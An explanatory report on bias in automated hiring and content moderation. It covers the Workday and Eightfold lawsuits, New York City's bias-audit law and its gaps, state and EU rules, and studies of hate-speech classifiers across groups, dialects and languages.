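Workday's last objection was that the collective would be enormous, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software. "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice," Lin wrote. The 1.1 billion figure also greatly overstates the size of the collective, because it counts applications instead of people and includes applications from younger people and to employers that had the AI features switched off.

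According to Chang, Lin added two features to the case in July 2025, both from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb, gives March 7, 2026, as the deadline for joining the case, and more than 15,000 people joined.

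### The rulings of 2026

In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. Two federal appeals courts, neither of which has authority over California, had taken that view. Workday also pointed out that Congress had tried and failed to amend the law to cover applicants. Lin rejected the argument on March 6, noting that the US Supreme Court had turned down similar reasoning about failed amendments.

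Lin followed a 2017 ruling by the same California court. Workday argued that *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, had undermined that ruling by ending the requirement that courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Lin replied that the 2017 ruling had not depended on deference, and that she could still find the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that she refused in July to allow an immediate appeal. Because appeals courts elsewhere disagree with her, this is one of the plaintiffs' weaker points, and they could lose it on a later appeal. The race and disability claims rest on other statutes, so losing this point would not defeat them.

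On June 22 Lin also let claims under California law go ahead, although many plaintiffs live elsewhere. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026) explains that an employer's agent can be directly liable under California law too. Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

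On September 14 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. People must opt in to a collective but not to a class. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also said that two companies had built the three features using different data, and that there was no evidence its AI had ever scored the great majority of the 15,000. Lin is due to hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

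### What the plaintiffs would have to prove

To establish a disparate impact, the plaintiffs have to show that a protected group did significantly worse, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the gap. Workday says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison shows why the plaintiffs' own experiences cannot prove their case, but it is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will tend to report rejections from every kind of employer.

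A better test would compare the gap between age groups at employers with and without the feature. In this invented example, the figures are the share of applicants who get an interview:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature off | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| Feature on | 12% | 7% | 5 points |

The feature cannot explain the two-point gap, which exists even without it. It might explain the other three points if the two sets of employers and their applicants were otherwise similar. Comparing the same employers before and after they turned the feature on would be more convincing. Even then, Workday could try to justify the disparity, for example by showing that the scores measured skills the jobs required.

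This test requires the ages, qualifications, scores and outcomes of many applicants. An applicant knows they were rejected, but not their score or whether the employer had turned the feature on. A correspondence audit would not separate the software's influence from the recruiter's. The plaintiffs therefore depend on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other.

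Discovery has so far left large gaps. In its *Discovery Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Workday's statement that it had no group-membership data for the material it used to evaluate bias. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs have since obtained does not include age, so their expert did not analyse it, and that the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could serve as a proxy for age.

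On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it to give legal advice. Beeler held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. According to PYMNTS, Workday still had to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits.

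For this reason, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests. The privilege may encourage companies to look for problems, but it also lets them keep the results from the people affected. New York City's bias-audit law, by contrast, requires employers to publish a summary of their audits.

Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Under Workday's contracts, the customers own the data (CDF Labor Law (2026)), and she found that Workday had no right to obtain it on demand. But some of the employers the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to get it from Workday. Workday and its customers thus refer the plaintiffs to each other for evidence, as they do over liability.

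The plaintiffs won access to Workday's own workforce filings because the company uses the same tools to hire its staff. The filings may show whether Workday knew of possible disparities, but they cannot show how its software scored applicants at other companies.

### The Eightfold suit

A lawsuit filed in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, another hiring-software vendor, relies on credit-reporting law instead. According to HR Dive, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collected personal information from unverified outside sources and used it to rank applicants by "likelihood of success" without their knowledge or consent. The case was ongoing in March 2026. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers certain reports used in hiring as well as in lending, and gives people a right to see their file and dispute mistakes in it.

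An applicant who relies on this right does not have to prove that a ranking harmed a protected group, so does not need data about thousands of other people. The plaintiffs must still establish that the law covers Eightfold's rankings. If they succeed, applicants could catch errors such as the one at Humantic AI, which attached a student's LinkedIn profile to someone else's email address.

The right to check one's file would do less about a biased formula. Eric Loomis could check the answers behind his COMPAS score but not how the software weighed them, and an applicant with an accurate file could likewise be unable to see how it was scored. Mobley's suit, unlike the one against Eightfold, could establish that a scoring system disadvantages a whole group, but only if the plaintiffs obtain the data.

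### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government has largely withdrawn from this kind of case. On January 27, 2025, the EEOC removed its guidance on AI hiring tools from its website. On April 23, President Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement (Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025)). In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, a separate law on discrimination in federally funded programmes.

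None of this changed the employment statutes, which still allow private plaintiffs to bring disparate-impact claims. Chang argues that the agency theory is also safe, because it rests on the word "agent" in the statutes and on ordinary agency law, not on EEOC guidance. The March 2026 ruling on age claims is more open to challenge, because Lin gave some weight to the EEOC's view of the law. If the commission reversed that view, Workday would have a better argument on appeal.

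The retreat also leaves more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs. The EEOC can investigate an employer and demand its records before anyone sues, while applicants have to find lawyers who will pay for experts and years of disputes over data. In January 2026 a judge said evidence indicated Mobley's lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360. The lawyers disputed the criticism and said the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of an advocacy group for older Americans, might join them (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026)).

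## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce on July 5, 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It requires employers to publish some data on how their software treats different groups, similar to what the applicants suing Workday have spent years trying to get. Few employers have published an audit, partly because the law leaves them to judge whether it applies to their tools.

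### What employers have to do

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank or classify applicants for a job or a promotion. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains that the law covers early screening as well as the final choice. It does not cover software that only searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply. The law applies only if the job is based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or is remote but attached to an office there.

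Before using such a tool, an employer must have had it audited within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either, but does not need the city's approval. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city 10 business days' notice of the tool and of the qualifications or characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the company's careers page is enough. Applicants can ask for a different process, but the employer must provide one only if another law, such as disability law, requires it.

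Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that the law does not define a violation as one tool, one job posting or one applicant. They put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for a single continuing violation. The law imposes duties only on employers, whereas Mobley sued only the vendor.

### The word "substantially"

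The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

If an employer bases its decisions 40% on a software score, 30% on an interview and 30% on experience, the law applies because the score has the most weight. If the employer raises the interview to 40% and lowers experience to 20%, the law no longer applies, even though the same software still counts for 40%, because the score no longer outweighs every other factor. Many employers use no explicit weights, which gives them even more room to describe the tool as one consideration among several. An applicant could therefore be scored by the same software at two companies, only one of which has to have it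 audited.

Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This would include some tools that hardly affect decisions, but an outsider could check whether the law applied.

### Working out the impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 200 of 400 applicants in one group pass and 35 of 100 in another, the rates are 50% and 35%, and the second group's impact ratio is 0.70, below the 0.80 threshold in the federal four-fifths guideline. The EEOC has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb", and it is least reliable for small groups. If the second group had only 20 applicants and seven passed, the ratio would also be 0.70, but three more passes would raise it to 1.00.

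Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Many tools score people instead of passing or rejecting them. For these, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the overall median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers choose their own cutoffs, which may be far from the median. In the example, suppose 200 of the 400 and 50 of the 100 score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 50 people, and 46 of them come from the larger group, the selection rates are 11.5% and 4%, a ratio of 0.35.

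### What the number misses

The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. It does not have to cover age or disability, so a company could comply and publish nothing relevant to the age claim against Workday. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, employers omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

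The ratio also doesn't account for applicants' qualifications. If a job requires a licence that 50% of one group and 35% of another hold, a tool that checks licences perfectly will have a ratio of 0.70. If one group is better qualified on average, a tool that unfairly marks down its members could still have a ratio of 1.00.

An audit can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on the pooled result if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. In this invented example, pooling hides a serious problem at the smaller company:

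| | Group A passing | Group B passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 100 of 200 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Large employer | 900 of 1,800 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 0.96 |

Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies posted audits of HireVue tools on their websites, and these audits had many identical figures and probably came from the same analysis.

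Missing data can matter as much as pooling. Some applicants do not state their race or sex, and the city does not allow auditors to infer it. Suppose that, in the original example, another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all of them belonged to the smaller group and none passed, its selection rate would be 35 of 150, or 23%, and its ratio 0.47. If all 50 passed, its rate would be 57%, higher than the other group's. Gerchick and colleagues applied this reasoning to real audits, 83% of which lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In the worst case, which makes the unlikely assumption that all the applicants with missing data belong to one group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

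The law does not require evidence that a tool predicts job performance, so even a tool that chose applicants at random would do well in an audit. When an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no standards. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Because the tool did not produce those scores, the audits provide no evidence of whether it treats groups equally.

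### What employers published

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices in October and November 2023, as a job seeker might. The students searched the websites, LinkedIn profiles and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything missing.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
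|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law by posting no audit. Some may not have used a covered tool, or may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the definition did not cover theirs. Others may have been waiting for an auditor or hiding a bad result. A missing notice is even weaker evidence, because employers may send notices by email or post, and the students, who did not submit applications, would not have received them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is obeying the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, so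 the law may have changed some behaviour that does not show up in a count of audits.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits from July 2023 to early November 2024, in reports from 31 organisations. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. An audit is valid for only one year, but the researchers could find 2024 versions of just 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

Most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies could come from what they counted. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.80, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. An audit covering two sexes, seven racial groups and every combination of the two has 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.80, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one.

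Published audits probably also show better results than unpublished ones. In interviews for another study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths guideline, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed low ratios for two groups. The law gives employers a reason to keep low ratios out of public view, because rejected applicants could use them as evidence in lawsuits, which may cost far more than the city's fines. The federal retreat from disparate impact has reduced the risk of action by the EEOC, but not the risk of private lawsuits.

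### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies that the city had already checked, where the city had found only one problem.

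*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. One reason may be that complaints didn't reach it. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never got through to the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. But a better hotline would not solve the main problem, which is that applicants can't complain about being scored by software if they never learn that it happened.

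In its reply, the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits. It agreed to track complaints, train staff, monitor the yearly deadline and consult the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.

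That defence is weak, because the department had barely looked for such evidence. All 32 companies were on lists of employers that had already published audits, so neither review examined employers that had published none. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

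### Changes in 2026

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and early priorities that include algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine can subpoena records, which could show how much weight an employer actually gave a score. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. More inspections could uncover missing audits, but many employers could still argue that their tools are exempt under the current definition.

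### Rules elsewhere

Illinois and California emphasize audits less. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. The Illinois law addresses the outcome directly, but somebody still has to detect the discrimination. California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep the related records for four years. They do not require bias tests, although a court may consider whether an employer ran any. The records could help plaintiffs like Mobley, who need data that employers might otherwise delete.

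Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the yearly impact assessments and, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies will still have to disclose their use of automated tools and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

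Colorado's law covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, uses a similar test and requires notice but no audit. Employers in both states may be able to claim, as in New York, that their software has too little influence to be covered, depending on how regulators and courts interpret these tests.

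The EU's AI Act classes recruitment tools and tools that help judges apply the law as high-risk. Unlike New York's law, it puts most of the duties on developers, who will have to check their data for possible bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and courts, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

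## Hate-speech classifiers across dialects and languages

Hate-speech classifiers tend to flag harmless posts that mention a minority group or use its dialect, and to miss abuse of the same group when the wording is polite. Hate speech is so rare that a classifier with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Accuracy and moderation staffing vary widely between languages, so some users get much less protection than others.

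### How a classifier learns the wrong signals

Developers train a classifier on posts that human annotators have labelled. Several annotators usually judge each post, and the majority decides the label. During training, the model adjusts its weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. It can then give new posts a score from 0 to 1. Some classifiers look for hate speech, which attacks people for a characteristic such as race or religion. Others look for toxicity, a broader category that Dixon and colleagues defined in 2018 as rude or unreasonable comments likely to drive people out of a discussion.

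Like Amazon's résumé model, a hate-speech classifier uses any word that helps it predict the labels in its training data. People who attack gay men often use the word "gay", so it appears in many posts labelled hateful. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) examined sentences containing neutral words for minority groups in a standard hate-speech dataset and found that annotators had labelled 85% of them as hate speech. A model trained on such data can reduce its errors by treating these words as signs of abuse. It will then tend to give a high score to a post in which a man merely says that he is gay. Adding harmless posts that contain these words to the training data would weaken the association.

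Dixon and colleagues built a set of 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, to measure this problem. In 2024 Hartmann and colleagues used some of these sentences, along with real posts, to test five commercial moderation tools from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's Jigsaw unit (Perspective). They replaced a word for a minority group with the corresponding majority word and changed nothing else, as a correspondence audit changes only the name on a résumé. Most minority words raised the tools' scores. The effect was strongest for LGBTQ+ people, and "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, enough to move a post from 0.4 to above a threshold of 0.6. Words for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than "white".

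### African American English

In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English were strongly associated with the toxic label in all the datasets they analysed, according to Ghimire's *How AI Fails* (2025). The dialect has its own grammar, in which "She at the library studying" is a complete sentence. An annotator who doesn't know the dialect may mistake ordinary phrases for rudeness, and a model trained on those labels will reproduce the mistake. As with COMPAS and arrests, testing the model against the same labels won't reveal the problem.

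Ghimire tested toxic-bert, a free and widely used toxicity model, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the standard American English tweets. At every threshold except the extremes, the model flagged more tweets in African American English than in standard American English.

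These figures may overstate the effect of dialect, because the two groups of tweets had different content. If one group contained more swearing or real insults, it would score higher for that reason. Ghimire also assumed that every tweet was harmless and used another model's estimates to identify the dialect. Toxic-bert is an older model, and its makers now recommend a successor. A stronger test would give a current model the same messages in both dialects.

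Applying one threshold to everyone does not correct a biased score. Toxic-bert scored a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman at 0.68, and the same sentence about a Muslim man at 0.90. A platform that removed everything above 0.70 would remove only the second.

### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group among themselves to show friendship or pride, which linguists call reclaiming the word. The same sentence can be affectionate from one author and hateful from another, and a classifier whose only input is the text cannot identify the author.

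In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQ+ and women's communities to judge posts containing slurs for their own community, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. The annotators said whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech if its author belonged to the community, and then whether it should if the author did not. Their two answers often differed.

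The researchers compared Perspective's score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it. For posts containing the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 when the annotators imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined someone else. Perspective therefore scored these posts roughly as though none of their authors were Black, and never below 0.40. For posts containing a common slur against women, its scores matched the annotators' judgments slightly better when they imagined a woman as the author. For a slur against gay men, the imagined author made almost no difference. One of the posts that Perspective scored much too high used that slur in its British sense, to mean cigarettes.

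Hiring annotators from the group concerned may not be enough, because these annotators often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement on whether to report a post ranged from −0.06 to 0.25, depending on the slur and the imagined author. Researchers generally regard 0.80 as high. Some of the disagreement came from missing context, such as whether a post was quoting a song. In interviews, annotators also described different personal histories with the slurs.

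The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, so the study cannot show how common each view is among Black or gay people. It does show that a few members cannot represent the views of a whole community. If a different handful of annotators would have produced a different majority, a classifier trained on their labels partly reflects which annotators were hired.

### What commercial tools get wrong

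Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to the five commercial tools. The table shows the tools' error rates on two of the four datasets. One contains mostly explicit abuse, and the other contains mostly implicit abuse, which relies on stereotypes or hints instead of slurs.

| | Explicit: harmless posts flagged | Explicit: abusive posts missed | Implicit: harmless posts flagged | Implicit: abusive posts missed |
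|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 58% | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 26% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Every tool missed more implicit abuse than explicit abuse. The errors also differed between groups. A third dataset, ToxiGen, consists largely of machine-written statements about minorities. In that dataset, Google's tool flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only half of them were toxic.

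To find out why the tools failed, the researchers read about 2,000 of the errors and estimated how much each word contributed to the score. Many of the wrongly flagged texts were neutral or descriptive sentences that named a group. Others were counter-speech, which quotes or answers an insult to oppose it. For most of the tools, implicit hate was the most common type the researchers identified among the missed posts. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores of some hateful posts.

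People can exploit the same weaknesses to evade a classifier by replacing a slur with a code word, changing its spelling or referring to a group indirectly. New code words keep appearing and old words change their meaning, so a model trained on last year's posts falls behind, as Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Take the Power Back*. In Hartmann and colleagues' sample, altered spellings accounted for at most 3% of any tool's misses, while indirect names for a group accounted for 8% to 15%. Correcting spelling would therefore have caught few of the missed posts. But the test posts came from research datasets, not from people trying to get past these tools, so the figures may understate the role of deliberate evasion.

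A single accuracy figure does not show most of these differences. HateCheck, a test set by Röttger and colleagues, sorts examples by the ability each one tests, such as handling negation, counter-speech or reclaimed slurs. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective did better on HateCheck than freely available models but still had trouble with all three. HateCheck did not cover dialects or implicit hate, so a model could pass it and still have two of the most serious faults described here.

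Almost equally accurate tools can also give opposite answers. On ToxiGen, Google's tool was right 63% of the time and Perspective 62%. But Google's tool wrongly flagged 39% of harmless statements and caught 64% of hateful ones, while Perspective wrongly flagged 1% and caught 25%. The two therefore disagreed on at least 38% of the harmless statements and 39% of the hateful ones, so a website's choice of tool would have determined whether more than a third of the statements were flagged.

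Much of this disagreement comes from the threshold. Perspective was far better than Google's tool at ranking hateful statements above harmless ones, so it would have caught many more hateful statements with a lower threshold. Hartmann and colleagues want vendors to give customers better guidance on setting thresholds. They also found that Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw did not disclose the dates of the models behind their tools, so customers cannot easily tell whether a change in scores comes from the posts or from a model update.

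Jigsaw will run Perspective only until December 31, 2026, and will not help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate product of this kind. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, for customers including the *New York Times*, and many researchers used its scores to measure toxicity. After the shutdown, researchers will be unable to rerun studies that relied on those scores, including the one by Chance and colleagues.

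### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 500 of 100,000 posts are hateful. A classifier catches 90% of them, or 450, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,500, or 1,990. Only 450 of its 2,440 flags are correct, a precision of about 18%. Harmless posts outnumber hateful ones by 199 to 1, so even a 2% error rate produces more false flags than there are hateful posts.

This problem does not show up in datasets where about half the posts are abusive, which researchers often use to test classifiers, as Hartmann and colleagues did. The next table shows results for the same classifier on 100,000 posts at different base rates. The three lower rates come from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), which measured them on Twitter.

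| Share of posts that are hateful | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test set) | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 0.60% (French tweets) | 540 | 1,988 | 21% |
| 0.50% (Turkish tweets) | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |
| 0.11% (Portuguese tweets) | 99 | 1,998 | 5% |

The classifier's error rates are the same in every row, but a flagged French post would still be about four times as likely to be hateful as a flagged Portuguese post. A platform that wanted equal precision would need a stricter threshold for Portuguese, which would leave more Portuguese hate speech online.

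Commercial tools have the same problem. Amazon's tool classified 92% of the explicit-abuse dataset correctly. If its error rates there held on Twitter, where an average of 0.29% of tweets across eight languages were hateful, only about 3% of its flags would be right. In the example of 500 hateful posts, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 0.45% of harmless posts if half its flags were to be right.

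### A day on Twitter in eight languages

Tonneau and colleagues started with all 375 million public tweets and retweets from one day in September 2022, collected about ten minutes after posting. Native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000 using Twitter's definition of hate speech. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

Only 20% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, and users may have deleted some of those themselves. After adjustment for differences between the tweets and their authors, hateful tweets were at most about 3 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, although the sample contained too few of them to rule out a moderate difference. Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month after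 the tweets appeared, but the researchers attribute most of what they saw to the earlier management, whose team had that month to act.

They then tested how well classifiers could have found the hateful tweets. Perspective did best in all eight languages. The table reports average precision, which measures how near the top of a ranked list the hateful tweets appear, not the share of flags that are right. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of tweets that are hateful.

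| | Share of all original tweets | Share that are hateful | Average precision | Hateful tweets gone after five months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.6% | 0.60% | 0.31 | 20% |
| Spanish | 6.7% | 0.32% | 0.28 | 18% |
| Portuguese | 5.4% | 0.11% | 0.21 | 9% |
| German | 0.7% | 0.25% | 0.12 | 16% |
| English | 27.6% | 0.19% | 0.11 | 26% |
| Arabic | 6.6% | 0.25% | 0.08 | 22% |
| Indonesian | 2.9% | 0.12% | 0.08 | 24% |
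| Turkish | 2.2% | 0.50% | 0.02 | 23% |

The ranking was about 50 times better than chance in French but only about four times better in Turkish. Turkish had the second-highest share of hateful tweets, so a shortage of them cannot explain its result. The removal rates in the last column are less informative, because the Portuguese figure represents three tweets out of 32 and the researchers found no significant difference in removal between languages.

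No classifier could catch most of the hateful tweets at any threshold without also flagging many that were not hateful. Many of the wrongly flagged tweets were offensive but attacked no protected group. Ranking tweets by score was still useful, because about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Enough reviewers could therefore find much of the hate by checking a small part of the platform.

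Tonneau and colleagues simulated how much human moderators could reduce engagement with hateful tweets. In the simulation, a classifier ranks tweets by hatefulness and early engagement (likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes), and moderators review them from the top. Three moderators check each tweet, and each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour. With the staff numbers that X (formerly Twitter) reported in 2023, this system would have prevented about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over the six languages with staffing data. The reductions were substantial in English, French and German, but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, which the researchers call "effectively unmoderated".

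That phrase describes the simulation, not the removals the researchers observed. The main cause of the simulated result is that Twitter had not hired moderators in proportion to the number of tweets in each language. At the simulated pace, 100 moderators could review about 27,000 tweets in an eight-hour day, roughly 2% of the German tweets posted on the day of the study but only 0.2% of the Arabic ones. Arabic also had a poor classifier, so moderators would have had to look further down the ranked list to find the same share of hate. Spanish and Portuguese had better rankings than German, so classifier quality cannot explain their result.

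Preventing 80% of engagement with hate in all eight languages would have taken about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue. With one moderator per tweet instead of three, the cost would have fallen to 2.6%. Moderating English alone would have cost 1.3% even with three moderators per tweet, far below the maximum fine of 10% of turnover under Britain's Online Safety Act. These estimates count only wages, and assume that moderators act quickly and always recognise hate. The assumption about recognising hate is optimistic, because the study's trained annotators agreed only moderately on what counted. Even so, the large difference in cost between languages suggests that a platform can protect English speakers fairly cheaply while leaving others with little protection.

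### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

Unequal moderation tools had visible effects on Facebook and Instagram during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked for an independent study of whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to do the study, and BSR published its findings in September 2022.

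BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had probably left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its systems detected far more potential violations in Arabic before anyone reported them. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the fighting. At the peak, cases rose to as much as ten times the normal level, and Meta did not have enough reviewers in either language.

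Dialect probably made the Arabic errors worse. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were likely less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, which is less common than other dialects. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. Those reviewers' decisions then became training data, so the classifier could learn their misunderstandings.

Other causes did not involve classifiers. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations followed US terrorism lists, which focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. Hamas governs Gaza, and the policy made no exception for praising a listed group's work as a government, so Palestinians could break the rules by discussing local politics. Meta also hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results after a contractor's employee added it to a blocklist because a US government list included the Al Aqsa Brigade. The hashtag usually referred to the Al-Aqsa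 Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

BSR found no sign that anyone at Meta intended to discriminate, and described the pattern as "unintentional bias", which resembles disparate impact in US law. Nobody knew what share of Arabic or Hebrew posts broke the rules, so the higher rate of Arabic removals per user does not by itself prove that an Arabic post that followed the rules was more likely to be removed. The lack of a Hebrew classifier and the individual mistakes BSR examined are stronger evidence of unequal treatment. BSR also found that Meta had wrongly removed content from Israeli accounts and missed incitement against both sides.

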